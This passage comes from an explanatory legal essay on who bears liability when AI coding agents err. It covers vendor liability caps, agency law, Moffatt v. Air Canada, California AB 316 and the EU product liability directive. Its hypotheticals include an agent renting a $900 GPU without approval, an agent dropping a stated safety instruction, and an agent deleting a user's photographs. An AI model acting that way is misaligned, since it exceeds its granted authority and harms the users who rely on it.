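The university could have capped its liability in the contract, but courts don't always enforce such caps. In the English case *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers Ltd* (1996), faulty software overstated the number of people liable for a local tax, so the council set the tax too low. The supplier's contract limited its liability to £100,000, far less than the council had lost. The courts held the limit unreasonable under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, partly because the supplier was a large company insured for far more. A small laboratory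 with little insurance would have a better case for a cap.

### What the supplier can recover from the maker

Suppose the university pays the $500,000 and tries to recover it from Anthropic, the maker of its coding agent, Claude Code. The university had spent $6,000 on Anthropic's services in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which apply to business customers, made the university responsible for judging whether the agent's output suited its purpose and whether a person should review it. The terms also limit Anthropic's liability to the fees of the previous 12 months, so the university could recover at most $6,000, or 1.2% of what it had paid. It might recover nothing, because the terms exclude consequential losses, and the payment to the client may count as one.

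OpenAI's business terms are similar. The table compares Anthropic's terms with the May 2025 edition of OpenAI's Services Agreement:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Checking output | The customer judges whether it suits the purpose and needs human review | The customer alone is responsible for evaluating its accuracy and suitability |
| Warranty | None for the service or its output | The service will match its documentation in all material respects, but OpenAI doesn't promise accurate output |
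| Indemnity | Claims that the customer's paid use of the service, or its output, infringes intellectual property | Claims that the service or its output infringes intellectual property |
| Damages | No lost profits or other consequential losses; a cap of 12 months' fees | The same, with exceptions such as gross negligence |

OpenAI has since replaced its agreement with an edition dated 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, quotes the new edition as excluding indirect and consequential damages, and an automated summary on that page gives the same 12-month cap.

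An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from certain claims. If the agent had copied protected code into the script and its owner had sued the university, Anthropic might have had to defend the case. Anthropic has no such duty when a client sues over a wrong accuracy figure. OpenAI's warranty is slightly more promising for a customer. If OpenAI's documentation said that the agent asks before selecting hardware, and the agent didn't ask, the customer could claim that OpenAI had broken the warranty, though the cap would still apply.

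OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for the actions of "dots and related agentic features" and require them to give clear instructions, set limits and review what these features do. The clause doesn't name Codex, so a customer could dispute whether it applies to a coding agent.

Beta services come with even less protection. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap its liability for a beta service at $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less. ConductAtlas' *Customer Responsibility for All Code* quotes older terms for GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, under which users keep all responsibility for their code, including any suggestions they include.

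There is a reasonable case for these limits, since Anthropic can't know what each customer will do with an accuracy figure and can't insure a $500,000 decision for $6,000 in fees. But Anthropic is also best placed to have the agent name the device in every user's report, and a low cap gives it little financial reason to do so.

The caps apply only as far as the law allows. Under section 1668 of California's Civil Code, for example, a contract can't exempt a party from responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury to others. An agent's choice to follow PyTorch's tutorial is very unlikely to count as either. The university would also have to make its case to an arbitrator in San Francisco instead of a judge. OpenAI's agreement requires arbitration too. Arbitration is usually private, so other customers may never learn how such a dispute ended.

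The university would probably do no better against PyTorch's developers, whose open-source licence disclaims warranties and liability.

### Why the agent can't be liable

In US agency law, an agent is a person or organisation that agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of this law by the American Law Institute, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them rather than as agents. A program cannot legally agree to such a relationship and has no money of its own to pay damages.

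A program can still commit its user to a contract, even if nobody knew what the program was doing. This is the rule under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state, including California, has adopted. The Act uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, but the term doesn't make the program a legal agent. Suppose the researcher's agent had found the laptop too slow and rented an NVIDIA GPU from a cloud company for $900. If she had given it access to a payment account, she would probably owe the $900, even though she never approved the rental.

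Treating the agent as a tool can also reduce the user's liability. In California, an employer is generally liable when an employee's carelessness at work harms somebody, even if the employer was careful. A coding agent isn't an employee, so this rule doesn't cover its mistakes. Anyone suing the university for negligence would have to identify a careless human, such as the researcher who didn't check the figure or a manager who set no rules for checking. If a research assistant had carelessly made the same choice, the assistant's carelessness would have been enough to hold the university liable.

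In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt uses agency law and the economics of delegation to analyse the problems of delegating to AI, whether or not the law counts it as an agent. Agents often know things their principals don't, have discretion over how to do a task, and may not act in the principal's interest. The first two problems appear in the example, since the device was in the session log and the task left the choice of hardware open. Principals usually manage human agents through incentives, monitoring and penalties. Kolt argues that these may work badly for AI agents, which act very fast and make decisions that people can't easily interpret. He wants new legal and technical systems that make agents' activities more visible and establish who is liable for them.

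To decide whether a researcher took reasonable care, a court could ask whether she gave the agent clear limits and supervised its work, as it would with a human assistant. But she may still miss the agent's choices if she supervises it as she would an assistant, so ordinary supervision might not be careful enough.

Some programmers fear that they will be personally liable for what their agents write. Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, imagines a judge who can't send a language model to prison but can sentence the person who signed off the release. An earlier post on the ploeh blog, *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?*, uses the example of James Robert Liang, an engineer who went to prison over Volkswagen's emissions scandal. The comparison is weak, because Liang pleaded guilty to taking part in a deliberate deception, while the researcher made an honest mistake. Her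 client would normally sue the university rather than her. Section 2802 of California's Labor Code generally requires employers to cover losses that employees incur by doing their jobs. The fear is more realistic for freelance programmers, who have no employer to absorb the loss.

### An airline and its chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is a well-known example of a company being held responsible for what its software told a customer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page on the same website ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

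Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called the argument "remarkable" and rejected it because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for all the information there. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, which came to $812.02 with interest and fees.

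The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the information was wrong or misleading, and that the airline was careless in giving it. Moffatt also had to show reasonable reliance on the information and a resulting financial loss. If a California court applied similar tests to the classifier, the company could probably prove everything except carelessness fairly easily. The university could still argue that it had tested the classifier carefully, but it couldn't avoid liability by blaming the agent for the figure.

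The case is a limited guide to liability for coding agents. The chatbot gave its answer directly to a customer, while the coding agent reported to the researcher, who passed the figure on. Air Canada provided no information about how the chatbot worked, so the decision doesn't establish that it used a language model. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal, so it doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract with passengers but didn't submit the relevant part, and with better preparation it might have had a defence.

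Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. The university couldn't easily make that argument against Anthropic, because the university had agreed in the contract to evaluate the output.

### Claims by people outside the contract

Someone with no contract would probably have to sue for negligence. In California, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care or skill, according to the California Legislature's bill analysis of *AB 316*. A claimant has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and caused the harm.

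Liability depends heavily on the kind of harm. Suppose a second company read the researcher's paper, concluded that the classifier was too inaccurate and dropped its own project. It lost only money, and California law generally does not allow negligence claims for purely financial losses. The state's Supreme Court applied this rule in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) to businesses that had lost income after a nearby gas leak.

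There are exceptions for some careless statements. But in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the same court held that an auditor is liable for negligent misrepresentation only to the people the audit report was meant to influence. The university's client would meet a test like that, but a stranger who happened to read the paper almost certainly wouldn't.

The law treats physical injury differently. Suppose a manufacturer of robot lawnmowers asks a coding agent to write the program that recognises people. The agent picks a backend in which one operation returns wrong numbers without reporting an error, and a mower injures a child. The manufacturer clearly owed the child a duty of care, and a court would ask how it had tested the finished mower. In California, the family could also rely on strict product liability, which requires them to prove a defect but not carelessness. A lawnmower is certainly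 a product, though whether software alone counts as one is disputed in US law.

California's AB 316 bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm" (text reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 316*, 2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It rules out the defence that nobody at the manufacturer had chosen the backend.

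AB 316 doesn't automatically make anyone liable. The family still has to prove its case, and the manufacturer can dispute what caused the injury and whether anyone could have foreseen it. The manufacturer can also argue that somebody else was at fault, such as a library developer who ignored a report of the faulty operation. But it can presumably assign fault only to people and organisations, so a jury would have to divide the blame without assigning any to the AI, as the mock jurors did in their second answers.

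Courts may find it difficult to separate the forbidden defence from permitted evidence about foreseeability. If the manufacturer had told the agent to use a tested backend and the agent dropped the instruction, the manufacturer couldn't excuse itself just because the agent acted on its own, but it might argue that no careful company would have expected this. That argument gets weaker as evidence like Wang and Zhang's becomes better known, because it gives companies reason to expect agents to drop stated requirements sometimes.

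### The European Union's new rules for defective products

In the European Union, a person injured by the mower could rely on *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces product liability rules from 1985. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists stand-alone software, software as a service and AI systems among the products the directive covers.

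According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A mower sold before then stays under the older rules. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same day as the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law. An injured person normally sues under national law. If a country misses the deadline, its courts have to interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but a claimant generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company.

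Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes
- the destruction or corruption of data that the person doesn't use for professional purposes

A purely financial loss doesn't count on its own. Most of the harm that a poor choice of backend causes at a company therefore falls outside the directive:

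| What happened | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| CPU fallback wastes 200 hours of a company's computing time | No, because the claimant is a company and lost only money |
| A company cancels a product because of a wrong accuracy figure | No, for the same reasons |
| A mower fails to recognise a child and injures her | Yes, if the mower was defective |
| A coding agent deletes a hobbyist's family photographs | Possibly, if the agent was defective and the photographs can't be restored |

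The two companies could still have claims under contract law, which the directive leaves to each country.

The child's family could sue the mower's manufacturer, which couldn't avoid liability by showing that an agent had written the program, or use its terms of sale to limit what it owes the child. The manufacturer might argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, a defence that member states can restrict. This defence would probably fail if a comparison with the CPU would have exposed the wrong numbers, because the test is what anyone could have discovered.

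A claim against the agent's maker would be harder. The agent was a tool for building the mower, not a part of it, so the family would have to show that the agent itself was defective. Choosing a common backend is weak evidence of that, although dropping a clear safety instruction would be stronger. The author of the faulty operation could be liable as the maker of a defective component, but the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If the manufacturer built such software into the mower, the manufacturer remains liable for the resulting defect.

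Once the family has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the agent's session log. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the mower was defective.

After compensating the family, the manufacturer could try to recover the money from the agent's maker. If the manufacturer used Claude Code as a business customer, it would face the same cap of 12 months' fees as the university, because Anthropic applies the cap to negligence and strict product liability claims as well as breach of contract.
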